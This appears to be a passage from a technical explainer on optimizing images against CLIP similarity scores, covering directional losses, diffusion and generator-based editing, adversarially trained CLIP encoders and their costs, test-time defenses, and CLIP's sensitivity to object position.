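Take an embedding space with only three dimensions and a text direction of (0, 1, 0). Suppose that one edit changes the image embedding by (0, 0.3, 0.1) and another by (0, 0.3, 0.9). Both move it 0.3 along the text direction, so a measure of progress in that direction alone would rate them equal. Their cosines with the text direction are very different:

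$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2+0.1^2}} \approx 0.95, \qquad \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2+0.9^2}} \approx 0.32.$$

The directional loss is 0.05 for the first edit and 0.68 for the second, which changed the image three times as much in an unrelated direction as in the requested one. In a real edit, the unrelated change could be a new background or a different face.

Comparing differences also removes most of the effect of the modality gap. Both image embeddings lie in the image region and both text embeddings lie in the text region, so the offset between the regions cancels. Moving an image's embedding towards the text region raises the plain score, but it would increase the directional loss if the gap is perpendicular to the directions in which texts differ, as in the analysis by Chowers and colleagues.

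The loss also discourages collapse. If a generator produced the same cat for every code, the changes from different dogs to that cat would point in different directions, and they couldn't all match the text direction. Gal and colleagues add that adversarial noise becomes harder to find, because one set of weights has to fool CLIP for an unlimited number of different pictures. This second argument applies only to training a generator. A program that edited the pixels of a single photograph directly could still satisfy the directional loss with noise.

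The cosine also ignores the size of a change. An edit of (0, 0.003, 0.001) has the same loss as one of (0, 0.3, 0.1), although the smaller edit would probably be invisible. The size of an edit therefore depends on other choices, such as the length of the training run.

To make training more stable, Gal and colleagues update only some of the generator's layers at each step. They choose the layers by running a StyleCLIP search with the weights frozen and checking which layers' codes change most, since changes made with a frozen generator tend to be realistic. They also asked 218 people which of two generated pictures showed the higher-quality cat, and collected 1,200 answers. Their method beat most competing methods trained on 5 or 10 real photographs of cats.

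Large changes of shape were harder. After training, the former dog generator produced cats, dogs and animals in between, and the team needed an extra network to move all codes into the cat-like region. The results also seem to have still lacked some variety, since *Improving Diversity in Zero-Shot GAN Adaptation with Semantic Variations* (Jeon, 2023) redesigned the training loss to match the spread of the directions as well as their average.

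Kim and colleagues applied the directional loss to a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise from a random starting image in many small steps. A deterministic version of this process can turn a photograph into noise and then recover it almost exactly. On faces, the average pixel error was about 0.02, compared with 0.09 for the inversion method they paired with StyleCLIP.

To edit a photograph, the program runs it part of the way back, then fine-tunes the model so that the forward run ends in a changed picture. The loss adds an identity term to the directional loss. This term combines the pixel difference from the source with, for faces, a face recognition term. Going further back allows larger changes. Going back 300 of 1,000 steps was enough to change skin colour, but giving a face the look of a Pixar character took 500 to 700.

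Kim and colleagues collected 6,000 votes from 50 people on edits of 40 portraits. Half were ordinary portraits, and half were hard cases with unusual poses, hands or fine details. The percentages are the share of votes for DiffusionCLIP over each competitor:

| Type of edit | Against StyleCLIP, ordinary portraits | Against StyleCLIP, hard cases | Against StyleGAN-NADA, ordinary portraits | Against StyleGAN-NADA, hard cases |
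|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, makeup, beard, tanned | 50% | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| Zombie, sketch | 89% | 95% | 71% | 80% |

For the edits in the top row, which a face generator can represent, people had no preference between DiffusionCLIP and StyleCLIP on ordinary portraits. The large differences appear where StyleCLIP's generator could not produce suitable pictures or could not reproduce the source.

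A separate test, on makeup, tanned skin and grey hair, also measured the cosine with the text direction, which was 0.17 for DiffusionCLIP, 0.16 for StyleGAN-NADA and 0.13 for StyleCLIP. Face identity similarity differed much more, at 0.70, 0.42 and 0.35 respectively. By these measures, DiffusionCLIP was much better at keeping the person the same but only slightly better at following the caption.

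All three cosines are far below the 0.95 of the worked example. DiffusionCLIP reached 0.20 on pictures of churches, and even then only 4% of the squared length of the embedding change lies along the text direction. Random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, so the alignment is well above chance. But Patashnik and colleagues expected image and text changes with the same meaning to be roughly parallel, and these figures suggest that they are only loosely aligned. A successful edit apparently changes much in the embedding that the difference between two short phrases doesn't describe.

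### Moving the embedding and decoding it

In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) edit photographs with what they call a text diff, which uses the difference between two texts and needs no search. They trained a diffusion model, the decoder, to produce pictures from CLIP image embeddings. To edit a photograph, they compute its embedding and run the decoder backwards to find the starting noise that, together with the embedding, reproduces the photograph. They then take the difference between the embeddings of a new caption and one describing the photograph, rescale it to length 1, and rotate the image embedding part of the way towards it. Decoding the rotated embedding with the same starting noise gives the edited picture.

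The rotation typically goes a quarter to half of the way from the image embedding to the text difference. If the two are at right angles, rotating a quarter of the way gives a cosine of 0.38 with the text difference and 0.92 with the original image embedding. In the examples, an adult lion becomes a cub, a winter landscape becomes an autumn one, and a Victorian house becomes a modern one.

A text diff passes no gradient through CLIP's image encoder, so it cannot search for noise that fools the encoder. The decoder was trained on embeddings of real pictures, and it renders the new embedding as a picture like those in its training data. This works less well for embeddings unlike those it was trained on. When Ramesh and colleagues gave the decoder raw caption embeddings, which lie across the modality gap, its FID was 16.55. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those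 of real ones, and lower is better. Adding a second network that first converts captions into plausible image embeddings lowered the FID to 7.99. Text diffs avoid part of the problem because they start from a real image embedding and only rotate it.

A text diff can't express more than the embedding represents. The decoder mixed up objects' colours when reconstructing pictures from their embeddings, and Ramesh and colleagues suspect that CLIP's embedding doesn't explicitly record which colour belongs to which object.

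### Averaging over crops, shifts and noise

Crowson and colleagues averaged the loss over altered copies of each picture. The program then looks for an image whose score stays high on average under random changes:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_a\left[\cos\big(f(a(x)), g(c)\big)\right],$$

where $a$ is a randomly chosen alteration, such as a crop, a shift or added pixel noise. All pixels may still change, and the encoder stays fixed.

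A fine adversarial pattern tends to depend on exact positions. Vision transformers often divide an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and a shift of a few pixels changes where the pattern falls within those patches. Averaging the score over crops therefore weakens many patterns that work in only one position. A large shape, such as a volcano, is still recognizable after the shift and keeps most of its effect on the score. Attackers use crops for a related reason, to make a change work on other models too.

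VQGAN-CLIP reports that random affine changes to the image (shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing) led to less clutter and fewer duplicated objects, perspective changes made the three-dimensional geometry more consistent, and added noise separated the foreground from the background. A random crop might cut out the object the caption names, but the paper reports that this caused no trouble in practice.

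Averaging alone is not enough to make the target recognizable when the pixels are optimized directly. Fort and Whitaker tried random shifts and pixel noise, together with three CLIP models at once, and the result had some structure but was still incoherent. Many patterns probably survive shifts and noise without looking like anything to a person.

### Building the picture from coarse to fine

Direct Ascent Synthesis, which Fort and Whitaker published in February 2025, uses no image generator. It writes the picture as a sum of components at different resolutions, from a single colour for the whole picture (1×1) up to the full 224×224:

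$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\left(\sum_{r}\operatorname{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

Each $P_r$ is a small picture of $r$ by $r$ pixels, which the program enlarges to full size and adds to the others. The tanh function keeps the result between black and white. Gradient ascent adjusts all components at once to raise the score, averaged over shifted and noisy copies and over three CLIP models, which stay fixed. Combining models improved the pictures only slightly, and a single model is enough, although some CLIP models gave poor pictures for no reason the authors could identify.

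This arrangement changes how easily gradient ascent reaches different pictures, but it rules out practically none of them. The 224×224 component could produce any noise pattern by itself. If there is a component for every size from 1×1 to 224×224, the program adjusts about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the picture has pixel values.

Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the method works, but part of the reason follows from the formula. In a simplified case, enlarging a component of 28 by 28 pixels turns each of its pixels into a block of 8 by 8. The gradient for one of the component's values is then the sum of the gradients for the 64 pixels in the block. If those gradients are equal and positive, the sum is 64 times the gradient for a single pixel, so in one step the coarse component brightens the block 64 times as much as the full-resolution component does.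 If the gradients alternate between positive and negative, they cancel, and only the full-resolution component responds. Smooth shapes therefore grow much faster than grain. A long enough run might still add grain at full resolution, but Fort and Whitaker stopped after 100 steps.

As evidence that the components make the difference, they compare three pictures: one from free pixels, the half-formed one described above, and a coherent scene from the full method. The comparison is visual, with no measurement.

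They did measure the power spectrum, which describes how a picture's contrast is divided between coarse structure and fine detail. In photographs, power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the spatial frequency, so patterns twice as fine have about a quarter of the power. In a generated picture, power fell at nearly the same rate, whereas white noise has a flat spectrum. The match shows that the picture isn't dominated by grain, but it is weak evidence of content, since random cloudy patterns can have the same spectrum without depicting anything. A method that favours coarse structure would probably also move the spectrum in this direction.

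To edit a photograph, the program starts from that photograph instead of a blank picture. In the examples, prompts change a road's surface, put a volcano in the background or cover the scene in snow, while the layout stays recognizable. The method has no perturbation budget, and the paper describes no identity term, so what remains of the source depends on starting from the photograph and running only briefly. The paper does not measure how much of each photograph remains.

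Fort and Whitaker also used the method to try to rebuild existing pictures, replacing the caption with each picture's embedding. The embedding has only about one number for every 294 pixel values, but two separate runs for each picture recovered its main objects, colours and overall layout, with different fine details. A preference for coarse structure contains no information about any particular scene, so the embedding must have recorded the objects, colours and layout.

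One unwanted solution survives all these restrictions. CLIP also responds to written words, and letters are large, stable shapes that score well at coarse resolutions and under shifts. Without a correction, the program can write the caption into the picture. Fort and Whitaker therefore subtract a multiple of the picture's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", which makes visible text costly:

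$$\cos\big(f(x), g(c)\big) - 0.3\,\cos\big(f(x), g(\text{"Optical Character Recognition"})\big)$$

For some scenes they used a weight of 0.6. They also subtracted similarity to "multiple exposure", to avoid several scenes on top of one another, and added phrases associated with high-quality computer graphics. The pictures look right partly because a person noticed these failures of the score and chose words to prevent them.

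Fort and Whitaker report no test with human viewers. They support their claims that the pictures are natural and faithful to the prompts with selected examples, and they acknowledge that quality varies between runs and prompts. The national flags they generated are recognizable but, in their view, far from perfect. A reader can easily see the subject of most of the published pictures, but it is unknown how often people would name it without seeing the prompt.

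### Changing only the colours

A much stricter limit is to allow only a few settings to change. *Language-based Color ISP Tuning* (Mayer, Noguchi and colleagues, 2025) does this for a camera's image signal processor, which turns raw sensor data into a finished photograph. The Sony team tuned one stage, a 3×3 matrix that mixes the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Each row must sum to 1 so that white stays white, which leaves six of the nine numbers free. A further limit keeps each number near its starting value.

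The program uses CLIP's gradient to adjust these numbers until the photograph scores highly for a phrase such as "A warm photo". Because the same matrix applies to every pixel, two pixels that match in colour before the edit still match afterwards. The program can't add grain, letters or a new object. When the neural editing system MGIE was asked for "A vibrant photo", it altered the texture of a roof and the lettering on a sign.

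On 24 test photographs, colour words worked well. "Warm" made the pictures redder and yellower, and "cool" shifted them towards blue and purple. Cultural references also had a visible effect, with neon greens and purples for the film *The Matrix*. Emotions were less reliable, and some photographs barely changed. When they did work, "happy" made the colours brighter and more vivid and "sad" made them duller, since a colour matrix can only change colours.

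Even six free numbers can give bad results if they may move too far. The team compared "vibrant" and "dull" versions of each photograph with a standard measure of colourfulness and with a separate rating based on CLIP:

| Largest change to a matrix entry | Difference in measured colourfulness | Difference in CLIP-based rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35.1 | 0.34 |
| 0.33 | 42.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 49.5 | 0.49 |
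| 1.00 | 61.3 | 0.48 |

The pictures looked unnatural to Mayer and colleagues from 0.50 upwards, although the CLIP-based rating at 0.50 was the highest in the comparison. They chose 0.25 by eye. They also found that a larger CLIP model separated the two versions less well than a smaller one, and they could not fully explain why. As with Direct Ascent Synthesis, the researchers judged the appearance of the images themselves. Mayer and colleagues suggest large user surveys as a better way to evaluate such edits.

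### How much of the meaning comes from the score

The number of free values doesn't explain which methods give recognizable pictures:

| What the optimizer changes | Number of values | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of a 224×224 picture | 150,528 | noise |
| StyleGAN2's latent code | 9,216 | realistic edits within the generator's range |
| StyleGAN2's weights, plain score | up to 24 million | perturbations, collapse |
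| StyleGAN2's weights, directional loss | up to 24 million | recognizable new styles and animals |
| Components in Direct Ascent Synthesis | about 11.3 million | recognizable scenes |
| Colour matrix | 9, of which 6 are free | new colours, same content |

Methods with far more free values than there are pixels can still give clear pictures. Clarity seems to depend on whether the easiest way to raise the score involves changes that people can see and interpret.

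The plain CLIP loss gave realistic edits when StyleGAN2's weights were fixed and perturbations when they were free, so restricting the weights determines whether people see anything new. Under the same restriction, changing only the caption makes the program produce a mohawk in one case and purple hair in another, which shows that the CLIP score determines which of the available pictures the search finds.

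The methods differ in how much visual knowledge the score has to supply. StyleGAN2 already represents what hair looks like and how light falls on it, so CLIP only has to select a direction in the code. A colour matrix leaves six numbers to choose. In Direct Ascent Synthesis, the resolution components contain no information about volcanoes or Cambridge, so the shapes and their arrangement have to come from CLIP. This is the best evidence that the gradients behind adversarial noise also contain information about how things look.

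These results don't allow an exact split. Measuring it would require producing pictures with the same CLIP similarity under different restrictions, then asking people who haven't seen the caption what the pictures show. The user studies described here measured other things, such as which of two edits people preferred or how well they thought a picture fitted a prompt they had already read.

### CLIP losses in image editing by 2026

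By 2022, other ways of making images follow a caption were displacing CLIP's gradient. Ramesh and colleagues cite a comparison from the GLIDE project in which classifier-free guidance worked better than CLIP guidance for generating pictures from text. In classifier-free guidance, a diffusion model makes its prediction once with the caption and once without, then exaggerates the difference. The caption's influence comes from the model's own training, so there is no separate score that an image could raise without matching the caption. *StyleGAN-Fusion* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the same signal to train StyleGAN generators for new domains, the task for which Gal and colleagues had developed the directional loss.

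Mitra, Kyriakakis and colleagues (2026) mention CLIP-guided searches and CLIP-guided diffusion only as related work. Their own method adapts a face generator to a new style using example pictures, without text prompts or a CLIP loss. They write that diffusion models have changed the direction of the whole field.

The two methods from 2025 suggest that a CLIP loss still has a specialized role where no trained editor exists for the job, or where the encoder itself is the object of study. Tuning a colour matrix needs no "warm" or "cool" training photographs, and the matrix is too simple for the optimizer to raise the score by adding noise. Direct Ascent Synthesis makes pictures without training a generator, and the paper also presents the method as a way to study what an encoder has learned. These few papers can't show how common CLIP losses are in editing software.

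## Training the encoder to resist small perturbations

The methods so far leave CLIP's weights alone and restrict how the optimizer may change the picture. Another approach is to retrain the encoder so that faint patterns barely affect its embeddings, and an optimizer has to make visible changes to raise the score. The usual technique is adversarial training, in which a program slightly alters each training picture to disrupt the network's output, and the network learns from the altered version.

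### An optimization inside an optimization

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the weights fixed and uses projected gradient ascent to search for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. A perturbation computed for the old weights may not work on the new ones, so the program repeats the search before each weight update.

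Mao and colleagues applied this to CLIP in TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). They started from the trained image encoder, left the text encoder unchanged and used ImageNet's class labels. Write $t_k$ for the caption of class $k$, $y$ for the correct class and $z$ for the perturbed version of picture $x$. The loss for one picture is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{|z_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{s_y(z)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(z)}}, \qquad s_k(z)=\cos\big(f(z),g(t_k)\big).$$

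This is an ordinary classification loss, computed on the worst perturbation that the inner step can find.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with this loss. It involves only the captions of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort how images relate to every other caption. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so training can change lengths arbitrarily. These changes don't affect CLIP's own classifications, but they can affect vision-language models such as LLaVA, which use the embedding before CLIP rescales it to length 1.

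Their alternative, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), needs neither labels nor captions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{|z_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon}\; \lVert f(z)-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f_{\text{orig}}$ is the original CLIP encoder and $f$ is the copy being trained. The loss is small when $f$ gives even the worst perturbed version of an image nearly the same embedding that $f_{\text{orig}}$ gives the clean image. Other systems can then use the new encoder in place of the old one without retraining.

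FARE's loss also limits the change in the score for every possible caption $t$:

$$\big|\cos(f(z),g(t))-\cos(f_{\text{orig}}(x),g(t))\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\lVert f(z)-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert_2}$$

Schlarmann and colleagues state this inequality for clean pictures, but it holds for any two image embeddings. If no perturbation within the budget moves the embedding by more than a tenth of its length, no caption's score can change by more than 0.2. This guarantee is weak because a lead of 0.05 is enough to decide a classification. The inner step of training also only approximates the worst perturbation, so an encoder's robustness has to be measured by testing.

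Current methods still build on these two losses. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes successors that combine an adversarial task loss with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, or train on web image-text pairs instead of class labels. Its method uses the text encoder's responses to limit how far the image embeddings drift. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TeCoA originally used two attack steps per image, and later work got better results with ten steps and a different optimizer. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten steps for both methods in their comparisons.

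### Why faint patterns lose their influence

Suppose two things in a photograph raise its score for "cat": an ear whose pixels are 100 brightness steps darker than the background, and a fine grain in which neighbouring pixels differ by 4 steps. For the grain to add as much to the score as the ear, the encoder must give it 25 times the weight per step.

An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can change the difference between any two pixels by 8 steps. This alters the ear's contribution by at most 8%, but it can reverse the grain, from 4 steps in one direction to 4 in the other. The grain then lowers the score for "cat" by as much as it had raised it. An encoder that relies on the grain therefore has a high loss after the inner step, and the outer step reduces the grain's weight.

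The gradient contains each pattern in proportion to its weight. In this example's ordinary encoder, the grain has 25 times the ear's weight, so gradient ascent mostly adds grain. After adversarial training, the ear has more weight, and gradient ascent darkens a region in the shape of an ear. The encoder can't lower the loss by ignoring every pattern, because TeCoA still requires the right class and FARE requires different embeddings for different photographs. It has to use differences that are too large for the attacker to undo.

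Real encoders are not linear, so this argument explains the tendency but doesn't prove it. It fits the account of fragile but useful patterns by Ilyas and colleagues, and the smaller perceptual manifolds that Salvatore and colleagues measured in robust classifiers. It shows only that a change has to be large to affect the score, not whether people can recognize the result.

### Text inversion on a robust encoder

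Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), the same four researchers who proposed FARE, tried this in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* with a procedure they call text inversion. It starts from a grey image with faint noise and adjusts the pixels directly to maximize the image's cosine similarity with a caption. It uses no image generator or components at different resolutions. The total change is limited, but pixel values can still change by about a quarter of the brightness range on average, which is enough to form a full picture.

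On ordinary CLIP, this optimization mainly produced noise. On the robust versions, it produced clearly recognizable features of the caption's subject, including famous paintings and public figures. FARE's training used no captions and only two passes over ImageNet, so most of the information about these subjects must come from CLIP's original training. Croce and colleagues conclude that CLIP had memorized these subjects and that adversarial training made it possible to extract them.

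The evidence for text inversion consists of example pictures. For a related experiment, feature inversion, Croce and colleagues also have measurements. They replaced the caption with the embedding of a photograph, reconstructed 100 photographs from MSCOCO, and compared each reconstruction with its original using several encoders:

| Encoder used for the reconstruction | Similarity according to ordinary CLIP | Similarity according to DINO |
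|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| CLIP after FARE | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| CLIP after TeCoA | 0.64 | 0.49 |

DINO, like DINOv2, learned only from images. The reconstructions from ordinary CLIP had almost perfect CLIP similarity to the original photographs but almost no DINO similarity. The reconstructions from robust CLIP had much higher DINO similarity, although DINO was not used to make them. They showed the original subjects, colours and structure, and sometimes even small details such as writing, although the embedding has only 640 numbers. Different random starts mainly gave shifted or mirrored versions of the same scene.

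Pictures made from captions were less realistic than these reconstructions. Croce and colleagues suspect that the modality gap is the reason.

Ordinary CLIP, without adversarial training, also produced interpretable pictures when the team averaged the score over 32 altered copies of the image. The robust encoders still gave better pictures with much less grain. This agrees with the earlier results on crops and shifts.

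### Agreement with human similarity judgments

The study mainly tested whether robust encoders' similarity scores match people's judgments more closely. In the datasets, people chose which of two pictures was more similar to a reference picture. The researchers measured how often the encoder gave the chosen picture the higher cosine similarity to the reference, where guessing would give 50%.

They used two collections. NIGHTS contains synthetic pictures that differ in properties such as pose, perspective, colour, shape and number of objects. BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with various distortions. The team adversarially trained the encoders at 4/255 on ImageNet, without any human similarity judgments. The table gives the agreement in percent:

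| Encoder | NIGHTS, ordinary | NIGHTS, FARE | NIGHTS, TeCoA | BAPPS, ordinary | BAPPS, FARE | BAPPS, TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 69.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 68.2 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 |

The first two and the last are vision transformers, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network. Agreement rose by 3.4 to 8.4 points in every comparison. When the team perturbed the reference picture by up to 4/255, the ordinary encoders' agreement on NIGHTS fell to zero, while the robust encoders kept 65% to 82%.

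The improvement seems to come mostly from reweighting information CLIP already had. After further training on the human choices in NIGHTS, an ordinary ViT-B/32 reached 94.8% and its FARE version 95.3%, so the difference nearly disappeared. FARE added only 0.7 points for DINO, which already agreed with people 90.2% of the time on NIGHTS.

The gain also depends on what people are comparing. The third collection, THINGS, tests picking the odd one out of three pictures that differ by category, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. Ordinary ConvNeXt CLIP scored 50.7%, the FARE version 51.2% and the TeCoA version 48.1%. Adversarial training apparently helps an encoder judge how similar two pictures look, but hardly helps it judge which kinds of things belong together. All three tests compare images with images, so they don't show that a robust encoder's score for a caption is closer to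 the meaning a person would assign.

### What robustness costs

Schlarmann and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy with the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, on ImageNet and on 13 datasets that the fine-tuning did not use:

| Image encoder | ImageNet, no attack | Other datasets, no attack | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
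| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA did well on ImageNet because its training used ImageNet's labels, but on the other datasets it lost 19 points of accuracy, while FARE, trained at 4/255, lost 12. Both misclassified about two thirds of the pictures attacked at the strength used in training.

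The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. On STL-10, which has ten everyday categories, FARE at 4/255 reduced accuracy only from 99.3% to 96.0%. On a dataset of car models it fell from 77.9% to 63.8%, and on satellite pictures from 62.6% to 18.3%. Car models can differ in small details, and adversarial training may remove some of the faint patterns that distinguish them. TeCoA, trained with the same budget, fell to 37.9% on the cars, so the removal of these patterns can't explain its whole loss. Much of that loss probably comes from training on ImageNet's captions alone.

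The fine-tuning took only about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training, even with ten attack steps per picture, because it went through ImageNet only twice. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) considers the loss of clean accuracy from such light fine-tuning too large, and instead trains CLIP adversarially from the start. It reports that this keeps CLIP's zero-shot abilities while making it much more robust. The drawback is that the program has to search for perturbations throughout pretraining.

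Robustness also weakens as the attack exceeds the budget used in training. Encoders trained at 2/255 lost between 17 and 23 points when the attack grew to 4/255. The effect was smaller when Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, using six target sentences on 25 pictures each. At 4/255, all 150 attacks succeeded against the original CLIP encoder, three against FARE trained at 2/255, and none against FARE trained at 4/255.

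Some protection remains against perturbations larger than the training budget. Croce and colleagues used encoders trained at 4/255 to detect unsafe pictures by their similarity to known examples, then attacked the encoders at 8/255. The FARE encoder still identified 75.0% of the unsafe pictures, compared with 4.2% for ordinary CLIP. But in their tests on NIGHTS, a large enough perturbation reduced a robust encoder's agreement with people to zero.

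Robustness also depends on the kind of perturbation. On BAPPS, the ConvNeXt encoder trained with FARE matched human judgments 19.0% of the time under an attack that limited the change to each pixel, the kind used in its training. The rate was only 6.0% under an attack that limited the total change instead, which allowed larger changes to fewer pixels.

### Typos and the text encoder

The similarity score also depends on the text encoder, which a robust image encoder doesn't protect. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) classified news texts by topic with CLIP's text encoder and let an attacker change one character in each text. The original encoder classified 44.5% of the texts correctly under this attack. Adversarial training raised this to 63.3%.

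Their method, LEAF, applies FARE's idea to text. For a caption $t$ and an altered version $t'$, the loss is

$$\max_{d(t,t')\le k}\; \lVert g(t')-g_{\text{orig}}(t)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $d$ counts the characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The team trained with $k=1$. Text has no gradient to follow from one letter to the next, so the inner step tries 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging one, and then tries 50 random characters there.

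A single random edit per caption gave 9.9 points of improvement, compared with 18.7 for the full search. For images, random noise is a far weaker substitute for an attack. Random edits probably work better on captions because a caption allows relatively few one-character edits, so a random one is often harmful.

A small change is also harder to define for text. Changing a pixel by one brightness step leaves the picture's content the same, but changing one letter can turn "cat" into "car". Training on such edits teaches the encoder to give "car" the embedding of "cat". Allowing them reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 65.5%. Excluding edits that produce a different English word avoided most of that loss.

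When Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for a text that matched a given embedding, they recovered a larger share of the original caption's words with the robust text encoder than with ordinary CLIP. For images, adversarial training similarly made the optimizer's solutions more readable.

### Perturbing the picture again

Test-time defenses alter the incoming picture and leave CLIP's weights unchanged. In 2025, Xing and colleagues found that faint random noise moves the embeddings of attacked pictures unusually little, and they based the test-time counterattack (TTC) on this. When TTC detects such a picture, it perturbs it again to push the embedding as far as possible from its current position, and so out of the region where the attacker put it. Deng and colleagues object that users have to set the number of steps by hand for each attack strength. Their own defense adapts the added noise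 to each picture, and they report 56.86% average accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, retested TTC on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs. Its accuracy was 90.5% without an attack, 78.8% after a one-step attack at 1/255, and 26.3% after 100 steps at 4/255. Their own method, which counterattacks several altered copies and averages the scores, reached 80.6% under the stronger attack. Both teams retested TTC while proposing rival defenses, so neither retest is independent. The attacks that both papers define also target only CLIP, but an attacker who knew about the defense could optimize through the counterattack too.

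## Which parts of a picture the score depends on

Adversarial training makes an encoder respond to larger patterns, but those patterns can still be anywhere in the picture. CLIP similarity is a single number for the whole image, so it can't show whether a high score for "a vase" comes from a vase, from the table under it or from the word "vase" on a label.

### From patches to one vector

A vision transformer with 32-pixel patches cuts a 224×224 picture into 49 patches, and one with 14-pixel patches cuts it into 256. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds one more vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. In every layer, attention gives each vector a weighted average of information from all the vectors. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one patch leaves less for the others.

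After the last layer, many versions of CLIP discard the patch vectors and use a linear map to turn the class token into the image embedding. Condensing many vectors into one is called pooling.

The last attention step, somewhat simplified, shows why the result has no location. Let $a_t$ be the weight that the class token gives to patch $t$, and $g_t$ how well that patch's vector matches a caption. The pooled match is

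$$b = \sum_t a_t\, g_t.$$

Suppose that all 49 patches have equal weight, a vase covers four patches with a match of 0.9, and the other 45 have a match of 0.1. The total is (4 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.1)/49, or about 0.165. The total would be the same if the vase were in another corner, or if every patch had a match of 0.165, perhaps because of a colour cast. In real encoders the weights are unequal. If the weight on the vase's patches drops to a quarter of its value, the vase's contribution falls from 0.073 to 0.018, although the vase looks the same.

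Some of the picture may never reach the encoder. The standard preprocessing shrinks the shorter side to 224 pixels and keeps only the central square, which removes a sixth of the width from each side of a 3:2 landscape photograph.

### Objects away from the centre

In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an object's position in the picture affects 17 models of the CLIP family, using 418 photographs from What'sUp, a dataset about spatial relations. Each photograph shows an object, such as a pot, on, under or beside a chair, an armchair or a table. Objects on the furniture are on average 6% of the picture's diagonal from its centre, compared with 19% for objects under the furniture and 26% to 27% for those beside it. The team therefore counted the 105 "on" pictures as central and the other 313 as off-centre.

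The models had to pick one of four captions: the object alone, the furniture alone, both together, or a wrong caption of the same length as the correct one. Only the caption naming both counted as correct, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Central objects | Off-centre objects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% | 17.5 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% | 31.0 |
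| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% | 41.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% | 55.2 |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 89.5% | 33.5% | 56.0 |
| SigLIP, 512 pixels | 97.1% | 69.6% | 27.5 |
| NegCLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.4% | 22.6% | 27.8 |
| DetailCLIP | 28.6% | 6.4% | 22.2 |

OpenCLIP is an open-source re-creation of CLIP. Its ViT-B/32 has the same design as OpenAI's but did much worse on off-centre objects, so training must matter as well as architecture. NegCLIP and DetailCLIP, variants meant to capture finer detail, did no better. All 17 models lost at least 17.5 points.

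An accuracy of 10.5% is well below chance, so OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 must have systematically scored another caption higher than the correct one. In an example from the paper, a model correctly matched a picture to "a pot and a chair" but switched to "a chair" when the pot was off-centre. "A chair" is also true of that picture, so the test measures whether the second object adds enough to the fuller caption's score to rank it first. This is a stricter requirement than the object having some effect on the embedding.

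Chew and colleagues built a second test, GRID, to isolate the effect of position. They took 100 pictures from each of ten classes in three standard collections (everyday objects, clothing and food) and pasted them onto textured backgrounds, with one copy of each in the central cell of a 7×7 grid and another in the outer ring. With objects one patch wide, four OpenAI and OpenCLIP models averaged 25.5% accuracy in the centre and 22.1% at the edge. Larger objects raised accuracy in the two OpenCLIP models whose results the paper plots by object size, but the gap between centre and edge remained.

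The difference of 3.4 points is far smaller than the differences on What'sUp. This is partly because the task is so hard that the models had little accuracy to lose above the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give. But GRID also has no second object. Position alone probably accounts for a modest part of the loss on What'sUp, and much of the rest probably comes from the piece of furniture in the middle, which was also available as an answer.

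### What pooling leaves out

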